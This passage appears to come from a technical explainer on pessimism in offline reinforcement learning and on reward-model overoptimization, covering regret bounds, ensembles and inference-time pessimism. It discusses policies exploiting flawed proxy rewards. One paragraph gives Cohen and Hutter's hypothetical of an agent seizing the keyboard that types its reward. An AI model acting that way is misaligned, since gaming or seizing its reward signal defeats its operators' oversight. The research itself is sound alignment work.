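This bound has the same form as their bound for any proxy, but it uses limits on the errors instead of the errors themselves. Subtracting α × u(x) from the estimate limits overestimates to (1 − α) × u(x), but allows underestimates of up to (1 + α) × u(x).

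In the original example, the limits must be somewhat wider than before to hold for all 101 options at once with 95% probability. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a u of about 0.064 for the well-tested option. For the others, u is 1, because an average and a true value that both lie between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1.

| Pessimism weight α | Infimum term | Supremum term | Bound on regret |
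|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

Raising α can never raise this bound, because no option's u exceeds the largest u. Buckman and colleagues nevertheless say that the best weight generally lies between the two extremes, which can be true of the actual regret. For example, when the option worth 0.95 is the only alternative and scored 1 on its trial, any weight above about 0.32 makes the chooser miss it.

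### Covering one good policy instead of every policy

With α at 0, the guarantee is useful only if the data are informative about every policy the optimizer might choose. No realistic dataset could cover every policy in a task with many steps, since the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations. With α at 1, the data need to be informative about only one good policy, which is much easier to achieve, for example by including demonstrations from an expert.

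*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) measures coverage with a coefficient C. For a single choice, an option's C is 1 divided by its share of the data. In a task with many steps, each combination of situation and action has a ratio, which is how often the policy would produce it divided by how often it appears in the data, and the policy's C is the largest of these ratios. In the worked example, C is 1.1 for the well-tested option and 1,100 for each of the others. A guarantee depends on the 1,100 if it needs coverage of every policy, but only on the 1.1 if it needs coverage of a single good policy.

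The difference matters even with plenty of data. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, for any dataset of at least 500 trials, there are problems where the best option has a C of at most 1.1 and picking the highest average has an expected loss of nearly 0.3. With lower confidence bounds, the expected loss is at most on the order of √(C/N), up to a logarithmic factor, where N is the number of trials. The same bound applies to the loss relative to any well-covered option, even if it isn't the best. So in the version with the option worth 0.95, the pessimistic chooser may miss that option but can expect to do nearly as well as the well-tested one.

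Pessimism isn't always the best use of the data. Picking the most frequently tried option has an expected loss that shrinks exponentially with N if the best option accounts for more than half of the trials. This imitates whoever collected the data, and it can fail completely if the best option accounts for less than half. The pessimistic rule behaves like imitation when its margin is very large and like picking the highest average when its margin is very small. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that no single setting of the margin is optimal both for data that come mostly from an expert and for more mixed data. This problem disappears when there are at least two situations with a separate choice in each. Lower confidence bounds are then close to optimal at every level of C.

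For tasks with a sequence of decisions, Jin and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy's loss is at most twice the sum of the margins on the steps that the best policy would take, so poor data about other steps don't weaken this guarantee. They also show that when rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, no algorithm can have a better worst-case guarantee, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

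### Gridworld and MinAtar experiments

Buckman and colleagues tested these predictions in 2020 on an 8-by-8 grid where an agent can move in four directions and one move in five goes in a random direction. They compared four algorithms. The first imitated the policy that collected the data, and the second used its estimates without adjusting them. The third subtracted a margin based on uncertainty. The fourth, which they call "proximal", subtracted a penalty for departing from the policy that collected the data.

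They varied the policy that collected the data from random to optimal, with 2,000 recorded steps, and separately varied the size of the dataset from one step to 200,000. The averages over 1,000 trials followed the predicted pattern. Imitation depended on the quality of that policy, and taking estimates at face value worked only with varied data. The margin based on uncertainty did better than the proximal penalty. That penalty remains however much data there is, so a proximal algorithm may never reach the best policy.

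The second set of experiments used neural networks on four games from MinAtar, a suite of simplified Atari games. Each dataset contained 500,000 steps from a near-optimal player that made a varying share of its moves at random. Buckman and colleagues tested only proximal pessimism here, because they knew of no sound way to calculate a neural network's uncertainty.

Using the estimates without adjustment worked well when the data came from random play and badly when they came from the near-optimal player. Imitation worked better the closer the player was to optimal. The pessimistic algorithm generally combined the strengths of both, imitating good play and improving on more varied data.

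On the game Freeway, the algorithm that penalised departures from the recorded behaviour barely improved on imitation. The algorithm that used its estimates unadjusted was nearly optimal there when the recorded player made an intermediate share of its moves at random. The data therefore evidently contained enough information to find a much better policy, and the penalty probably kept the first algorithm from using it. Lowering the estimates according to their uncertainty might have avoided this, but this experiment doesn't show whether it would.

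The MinAtar results are also less precise than the grid results, because they average three runs and performance swung widely during training. The experimenters tuned the settings on one game, Breakout, and used the same pessimism weight of 0.25 everywhere.

### The minimax objection

A minimax-optimal rule has the smallest possible worst-case regret. Xiao and colleagues prove that optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules are equally good by this standard, up to a logarithmic factor. The data can't show whether the option with the fewest trials is the best or the worst.

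One way to judge a rule is to compare its regret on each problem with the lowest regret that any reasonable rule achieves on that problem. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can come close to this standard on every problem when the dataset is fixed, although some rules can when the learner keeps collecting data.

The proof uses pairs of mirror-image problems. Suppose one of two options is worth 1 and the other 0, and the data contain 16 readings of each, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. Picking the higher average gives the wrong option 0.23% of the time. A rule that picks the first option unless the second leads by more than half a point is wrong only 0.001% of the time if the first option is better, but 7.9% of the time if the second is. No rule can match the best performance on both problems.

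As the dataset grows, the ratio between a rule's regret and the lowest achievable regret becomes arbitrarily large on some problem. A large ratio can make little practical difference, because both regrets can be tiny. For example, with 64 readings of each option and a required lead of a quarter of a point, picking the higher average is wrong less than once in 100 million cases, and the favourable bias makes errors 10,000 times rarer still.

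Pessimism still works in more cases than optimism because it needs good data on only one good option, whereas optimism needs good data on every option worse than some good one. Xiao and colleagues' guarantee for the neutral rule requires both conditions. They simulated the three rules on problems where a random half or quarter of the options had good data. As the number of options grew, the share of problems on which pessimism did best approached 100%. With only two options, pessimism and optimism each did best on half of the problems.

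Xiao and colleagues found that pessimism does better when the regret on each problem is divided by how hard it is to estimate the best option's value. They measure this difficulty as the expected error of a good estimator that already knows which option is best. With pessimism, the ratio is at most a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the number of observations, while with the neutral and optimistic rules it grows without limit on some sequences of datasets, even after allowing for that logarithmic factor.

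In the original worked example, 1,000 trials determine the best option's value to within about 0.01 on average, so a regret of 0.2 is a serious failure. In the version with an option worth 0.95, the data contain only one trial of the best option, so the criterion allows a much larger regret. Jin and colleagues can call pessimism optimal without contradicting the objection because, according to Xiao and colleagues, the proof by Jin and colleagues also weights problems by the uncertainty about what the optimal policy would do.

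Whether this criterion supports pessimism depends largely on the choice of weights. It gives designers a good reason to be pessimistic if they accept missing an excellent but barely tested option as long as the system makes full use of well-tested ones, but not if they mind both failures equally. Xiao and colleagues present the criterion as a description of when pessimism helps.

### Pessimism as a safety proposal

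Counting trials helps little when an agent almost never meets the same situation twice. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, propose an agent that is pessimistic about how the whole world works. It considers many models of the world and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. To choose a plan, it takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to a threshold β, such as 95%. It rates each plan by its lowest expected reward under any of these models, and picks the plan with the highest rating.

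Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor, which may be a person or an existing safe policy. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor according to its beliefs. It lets the mentor act if the mentor's expected reward under those models exceeds the agent's own pessimistic rating by more than a random amount, or if every plan is rated zero.

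Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. Their main safety result is that, for any event that has never happened and is within certain limits of complexity, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

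The proof relies on a model that matches the true world exactly until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can refute this model before the event occurs. If β is high enough to include it, any plan that would immediately cause the event gets a rating of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or lets the mentor act. The probability that the agent never causes the event first is at least

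1 − (1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the true model's initial probability and c is the catastrophe model's initial probability divided by w.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is one in a thousand and c is one in ten, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.999999, and a β of 0.95 guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time at the start, so that the agent learns which model is true. If this raised w to one half, a β of 0.9995 would be enough for the same guarantee. But watching the mentor would not raise c, because the two models make identical predictions until the event occurs.

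The result also depends on several assumptions:

- The true world is among the models the agent considers, and so is the catastrophe model for each event that the guarantee covers.
- The rewards the agent actually receives always stay above some fixed positive number.
- The mentor can be trusted not to cause the catastrophe, because the theorem restricts only the agent's own actions.

Pessimism makes the agent considerably less useful. Nobody could run the agent with a rich set of models, because the calculations would be intractable. It is guaranteed to match the mentor only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes. The theorem also applies to good and bad novelty alike, so enough pessimism to prevent an unprecedented disaster can also prevent an unprecedented success.

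The agent can still improve on its mentor in familiar ways. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns a reward of 1 and tails only 0.5. Whatever the value of β, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter expect larger gains over human mentors, because people often overlook patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. Their argument for this is informal, and nobody has proved the claim for complex environments.

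Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that pessimism could protect against a misleading reward signal, though they stress that this doesn't settle the problem. Suppose an operator types the agent's reward on a keyboard. The agent's observations fit both a model in which reward is whatever number someone types and one in which reward is the operator's satisfaction. Seizing the keyboard would earn a high reward under the first model and a low one under the second. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize it to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both models would rate the plan by the second and probably leave the keyboard alone.

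## Do pessimistic and ensemble-penalised reward models work?

A reward model mostly scores answers that nobody has judged before, so developers who want a pessimistic score can't estimate uncertainty by counting past trials, as a firm can with its options. Some instead train several reward models and lower the score where the models disagree. Others lower the score for answers that look unusual. Both approaches have reduced overoptimization in experiments, but neither reliably catches a mistake that all the models make.

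### How far true reward rises before it falls

Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the rise and fall of true reward in their 2022 experiments, where a large "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to train and test proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. As optimization against a proxy increased, the gain in true reward closely followed

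d × (a − b × d) for best-of-N, and d × (a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the proxy and its training data. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at zero when d is twice as large, which means four times the KL divergence. If the peak comes at N = 19, for example, the formula implies that the whole gain has disappeared by about N = 8,100. The experimenters chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

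Larger proxies and more training data gave higher true rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Training on preferences without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimization, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for the true reward. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

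More preference data raises the peak true reward, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. As they increased the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000, the highest true reward across all values of N grew roughly in line with √(log M), so each tenfold increase in data added less than the one before.

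Their theory explains why. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so a policy that learns only from them can't do better than picking the best of those 2M. If true rewards are normally distributed, the best of 2M exceeds the average by at most √(2 log 2M) standard deviations. The data can't confirm this square-root formula, because log M fits nearly as well for the smallest proxy, and slightly better when the labels are noisy. Under either formula, a developer who wants to search much harder would need enormously more data.

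### Three ways to combine reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried to get more out of the same data by training several reward models, known as an ensemble. They compared three rules for turning the members' scores into one:

- the mean of the scores
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimization
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization

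Suppose three reward models score four answers, and λ is 0.1:

| Answer | Scores | True reward | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 2, 1 | 1 | 5.00 | 1 | 2.53 |
| B | 5, 5, 4 | 5 | 4.67 | 4 | 4.64 |
| C | 8, 8, 8 | 0 | 8.00 | 8 | 8.00 |
| D | 9, 9, 2 | 9 | 6.67 | 2 | 5.58 |

If only A and B are available, the mean picks A because one model scores it far too high. The minimum picks B, and so does the variance rule for any λ above about 0.014. If C is also available, all three rules pick it, although it is worthless. The models' scores for C agree, so there is nothing to penalize.

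A cautious rule can reject the best answer. When the options are A, B and D, the best is D. The mean picks it, and so does the variance rule unless λ exceeds about 0.19, in which case it picks B. The minimum also picks B, because one model scores D too low.

The minimum of an ensemble's scores overestimates an answer only if every member does, and then only by the smallest of their errors. But if any member underestimates the answer, the minimum underestimates it by as much as the lowest-scoring member does. Using the minimum therefore reduces the part of regret that comes from overestimating the chosen answer and increases the part that comes from underestimating the best one.

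These rules also require the members' scores to share a zero point, which preference comparisons don't determine. If one model scored everything 20 points lower than the others, the minimum would just be that model's score. To prevent this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

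### What the early ensemble experiments found

Coste and colleagues treated the scores from a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds, which changed the order of the data and the starting weights of the layer that outputs the score. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human judges.

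With best-of-12,500 sampling and ensemble members of 44 million parameters each, all three rules achieved about 30% more true reward than a single reward model on average. With noisy labels, the improvement reached about 75%. The minimum and the variance rule showed no overoptimization in either case, but the mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy.

With clean labels, the plain mean also achieved most of the gain, so most of it came from having several models. Averaging partly cancels the members' individual errors, even without pessimism. The pessimistic rules made a clearer difference when the labels were noisy.

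In reinforcement learning, a harder test, the minimum and variance rules reduced overoptimization over 3,000 steps of PPO but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of true reward. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which significantly reduced true reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using preferences from human judges. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

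The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data, but they disagreed about which answers were best. Two models with different pretraining chose a different answer from the same 16 more than half the time, both for summaries and for replies by an assistant. On the summarization task, a larger reward model judged how often the selected summary beat one from the starting policy:

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
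|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Mean of five models, different fine-tuning | 87.3% |
| Mean of five models, different pretraining | 90.0% |

The choice of rule mattered little here, and the mean usually performed best or close to it. Weaker optimization may partly explain the difference from the earlier study, because Eisenstein and colleagues selected from at most 64 answers. Under reinforcement learning, the larger model's score sometimes fell while the training objective was still improving. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles whose members had different pretraining.

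### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that reinforcement learning had exaggerated, and found five that ensembles did not prevent:

- The assistant wrote about half its replies as lists, although only about 8% of the replies in the preference data had that format, whether the judges had preferred or rejected them.
- Summaries doubled in length.
- The longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with its source also doubled.
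- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter.
- Under the same reward, they also left out more of the numbers.

Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. Some came from mild preferences in the data. For example, the judges had slightly favoured longer summaries, and the reward models extended that preference to lengths the judges had never seen.

Adding models to an ensemble doesn't remove the error they share. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part with variance s² and an individual part with variance u², and that the individual parts are independent. The mean of k models then has an error variance of s² + u²/k. With s² = u² = 1, using five models instead of one reduces the variance from 2 to 1.2, but adding more can't reduce it below 1.

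The variance between the ensemble members' scores depends only on their individual errors, because a shared error moves all the scores together. A penalty based on disagreement therefore does not reflect shared error, however large. Pretraining the members differently helps if it turns some of the shared error into individual error. Errors from the preference data or the judges remain, and correcting them requires new judgements of the answers that score too highly because of them.

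Optimization also makes agreement among the members less informative, because an optimizer searching for a high penalized score favours answers like C, which all the members overrate, over answers like A. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to estimate their uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but to underestimate it far from the training data, where a strongly optimized policy ends up.

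### One formula for the three rules

The three rules look like separate inventions, but they are closely related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a reward model that gives each answer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single score. They imagine an adversary who replaces this distribution with a less favourable one. The adversary wants a low average reward but pays β times the KL divergence between the two distributions. The pessimistic score is the lowest total of average reward and payment that the adversary can reach, and it equals

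−β × log(expected value of e^(−r/β)),

where r is the uncertain reward.

If r is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the adversary does best by shifting the whole distribution down by some amount m. The KL divergence of that shift is m²/(2σ²), so the total is

μ − m + β × m²/(2σ²).

The lowest total comes at m = σ²/β, where it is μ − σ²/(2β). This is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

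For an ensemble, the distribution gives each member's score equal probability. A very large β makes any change too expensive for the adversary, so the result approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, changes become free, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, and the result approaches the minimum. For answers A and B above:

| β | A, full formula | A, variance rule | B, full formula | B, variance rule |
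|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.88 | 4.88 | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| 5 | 3.21 | 2.53 | 4.64 | 4.64 |
| 1 | 1.79 | −7.33 | 4.55 | 4.56 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | −118.33 | 4.11 | 3.56 |

At small β, the variance rule gives A a score far below 1, which is the lowest score any member gave it. The rule keeps only the first two terms of a series whose later terms depend on the distribution's shape, so it also can't distinguish one unusually high score from one unusually low score. Scores of −2, 8 and 9 have the same mean and variance as A's 12, 2 and 1, so the variance rule gives both answers 2.53 at β = 5. The full formula gives A 3.21 and the other answer 2.39.

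Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because the later terms are hard to estimate from a few scores. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% of the true variance when the ensemble has five members.

The formula shows what a given degree of pessimism implies, but not whether pessimism is the right choice. If the distribution correctly described everything the developer knew, its mean would be the posterior mean, and ranking by anything else could only worsen the average result. Hahami and colleagues also use a Bayesian model without an adversary to derive an optimistic version, which adds σ²/(2β) for a normal distribution. A penalty improves the average result only if the mean tends to be too high where the uncertainty is large. This is likely among top-scoring answers if nobody has shrunk the scores to allow for noise.

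### Pessimism when choosing among samples

Best-of-N has one setting, N, and raising it finds both better answers and larger errors. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as probable as it is under the starting model. If the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary samples is ε², the mean squared error on selected answers is therefore at most N × ε², and the average error is at most √N × ε. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that in some cases regret does grow in proportion to √N, apart from logarithmic factors.

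Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, gives each sampled answer a weight of

max(0, (score − c)/β),

where the algorithm chooses c so that the weights average 1. It then returns an answer at random, with a probability proportional to its weight. The highest possible weight is roughly the maximum score divided by β, so a rare answer stays rare however many samples the model draws.

Suppose 89.9% of a model's answers are ordinary and score 0.5, 10% are good and score 0.8, and 0.1% are worthless but score 1. With the best settings for each method, apart from the deliberately excessive N = 5,000, the results are:

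| Method | Good | Ordinary | Worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 45 | 94.8% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Best of 5,000 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Best policy under a KL penalty, β = 0.07 | 77% | 9% | 14% |
| Inference-time pessimism, β = 0.03 | 98.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% |

The KL penalty does worse because the best policy under it multiplies probabilities by e^(score/β), which grows much faster than linearly. Any value of β that makes good answers much more common than ordinary ones also heavily favours the worthless ones. Huang and colleagues prove that their method's worst-case regret is within a constant factor of the best possible, given how well the starting model covers good answers and how accurate the reward model is. Chi-squared preference optimization, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, builds a similar penalty into direct training on preferences.

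The tests of inference-time pessimism used questions with known answers, Phi-3-Mini as the language model, and a budget of 8,192 samples. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the unaided model, with pessimism before the slash and best-of-N after it.

| Reward model | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU (maths and chemistry) | MATH (harder maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
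| Gemma-RM | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama-RM | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| Armo-RM | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

Pessimism did better than best-of-N in eight of the twelve comparisons and was never worse by as much as one point, but many of the differences are not statistically significant. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the experimenters used the best β for each case but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N. Best-of-N would probably have done better with a well-chosen N. Huang and colleagues suspect that the advantage is small because every answer in these tasks is either right or wrong. Their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal in such tasks.

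The clearer benefit is robustness. With OASST on GSM8K, accuracy under best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the pessimistic method's accuracy kept rising. The guarantee is slightly weaker, since accuracy may fall with more samples if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it should not fall below that level.

### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this method too conservative because it discourages all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. Their own method, caution, trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. A large prediction error on a new answer suggests that the reward model is processing something unfamiliar, so caution subtracts λ times the squared error from that answer's reward.

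The idea reverses a technique from reinforcement learning that gives agents a bonus for unpredictable situations to encourage exploration. The predictor needs no human labels, since it trains on the language model's own answers to a set of prompts.

The experimenters used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the OASST reward model and trained the predictor only on GSM8K. They selected from up to 512 answers on three benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy at N = 512.

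| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward and penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the combined score also beat best-of-N's peak of 79.3%, so the penalty did more than prevent the decline at large N. On the other two benchmarks, however, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's failure on harder problems.

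### Does the penalty track error or novelty?

Yu and colleagues' predictor is trained without information about whether answers are correct. The version that used the reward model's activations reached 81.0% on GSM8K at N = 512, while a version that predicted a random network's activations reached at most 74.9%, so what the reward model has learned seems to matter. But the penalty measures unfamiliarity, and it helps only where unfamiliar answers are more likely to be overrated.

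Larger predictors predicted the reward model's activations with about half the error of small ones, but selecting answers with them was usually slightly less accurate. Yu and colleagues think the larger predictors also learned to reconstruct unusual answers, which made them worse at flagging those answers.

Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, a long wrong answer that ignored the required format fell from first of 1,000 by reward to 996th after the penalty. In another, a short correct answer in the required format rose from 976th to first. Both changes were improvements, but a penalty that detects bad formatting wouldn't necessarily detect a subtle mistake in a well-formatted answer.

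Novel answers can also be excellent. Suppose the rare answers that score 1 in the numerical example above really are the best ones. Inference-time pessimism would still return them only 1.7% of the time, whereas best-of-5,000 would return them 99.3% of the time. The algorithm can't distinguish excellent rare answers from overestimated ones, because the scores and probabilities are the same in both cases. Pessimism therefore does the most harm when unusual options are often good, as with the barely tested options in the previous section. A developer who wants an original proof would lose more from it than one who wants routine answers in a standard style.

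### Who sets the size of the penalty?

The best penalty size depends on how wrong the reward model is, which the developer usually doesn't know. In the numerical example, a β of 0.1 instead of 0.03 would make inference-time pessimism return ordinary answers 62% of the time, and a β below 0.0002 would make it return only the worthless ones. In Huang and colleagues' theory, the best value also depends on how well the starting model covers good answers, which is usually unknown too.

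Hahami and colleagues suggest setting λ to 1/(2β) by default in the variance rule, where β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. But they acknowledge that β serves a different purpose in each place and need not have the same value in both. For the KL penalty of 0.01 that worked well in Coste and colleagues' PPO runs, the default λ would be 50, while the most effective λ in the best-of-N runs was 0.5. A λ of 50 would also make the result very sensitive to errors in the variance, which is hard to estimate from five scores.

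The experimenters tuned their methods using the true reward. Coste and colleagues chose the λ for best-of-N and the KL penalties that scored best under the gold model. Huang and colleagues chose β by accuracy on questions with known answers. A developer can do the same for mathematics, but has no gold model for open-ended requests and would need new human judgements of the selected answers.

Some methods are less sensitive than others to a poor choice of penalty weight. Caution scored between 79.8% and 81.0% on GSM8K at N = 512 for every weight from 0.6 to 1, where 1 means ignoring the reward. At a weight of 0.2 it scored 72.5%, barely more than with no penalty. Coste and colleagues also found that many reasonable values of λ worked.

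### How hard did the optimizers search?

A penalty can look complete only because the search was too weak to find the errors it misses. Suppose one answer in 100,000 contains a mistake that every reward model overrates and no penalty detects. The chance that it appears among the samples for a given prompt depends on the size of the search:

| Experiment | Largest N | KL divergence | Chance of drawing the faulty answer |
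|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstein and colleagues | 64 | 3.2 | 0.06% |
| Yu and colleagues | 512 | 5.2 | 0.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | 8,192 | 8.0 | 8% |
| Coste and colleagues | 12,500 | 8.4 | 12% |

An error this rare would hardly have affected the average results of the two smaller searches. Searches of that size are realistic for a chatbot that compares a few answers before replying, but their results are weak evidence of how a policy would behave after thousands of training steps against the same penalized reward.

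Such training can make a rare faulty answer common. In both of the early studies, reinforcement learning sometimes overoptimized against ensembles that had worked in best-of-N. A developer who trains against a pessimistic reward therefore still needs to limit how far the policy moves and to collect fresh judgements of the answers it moves towards.
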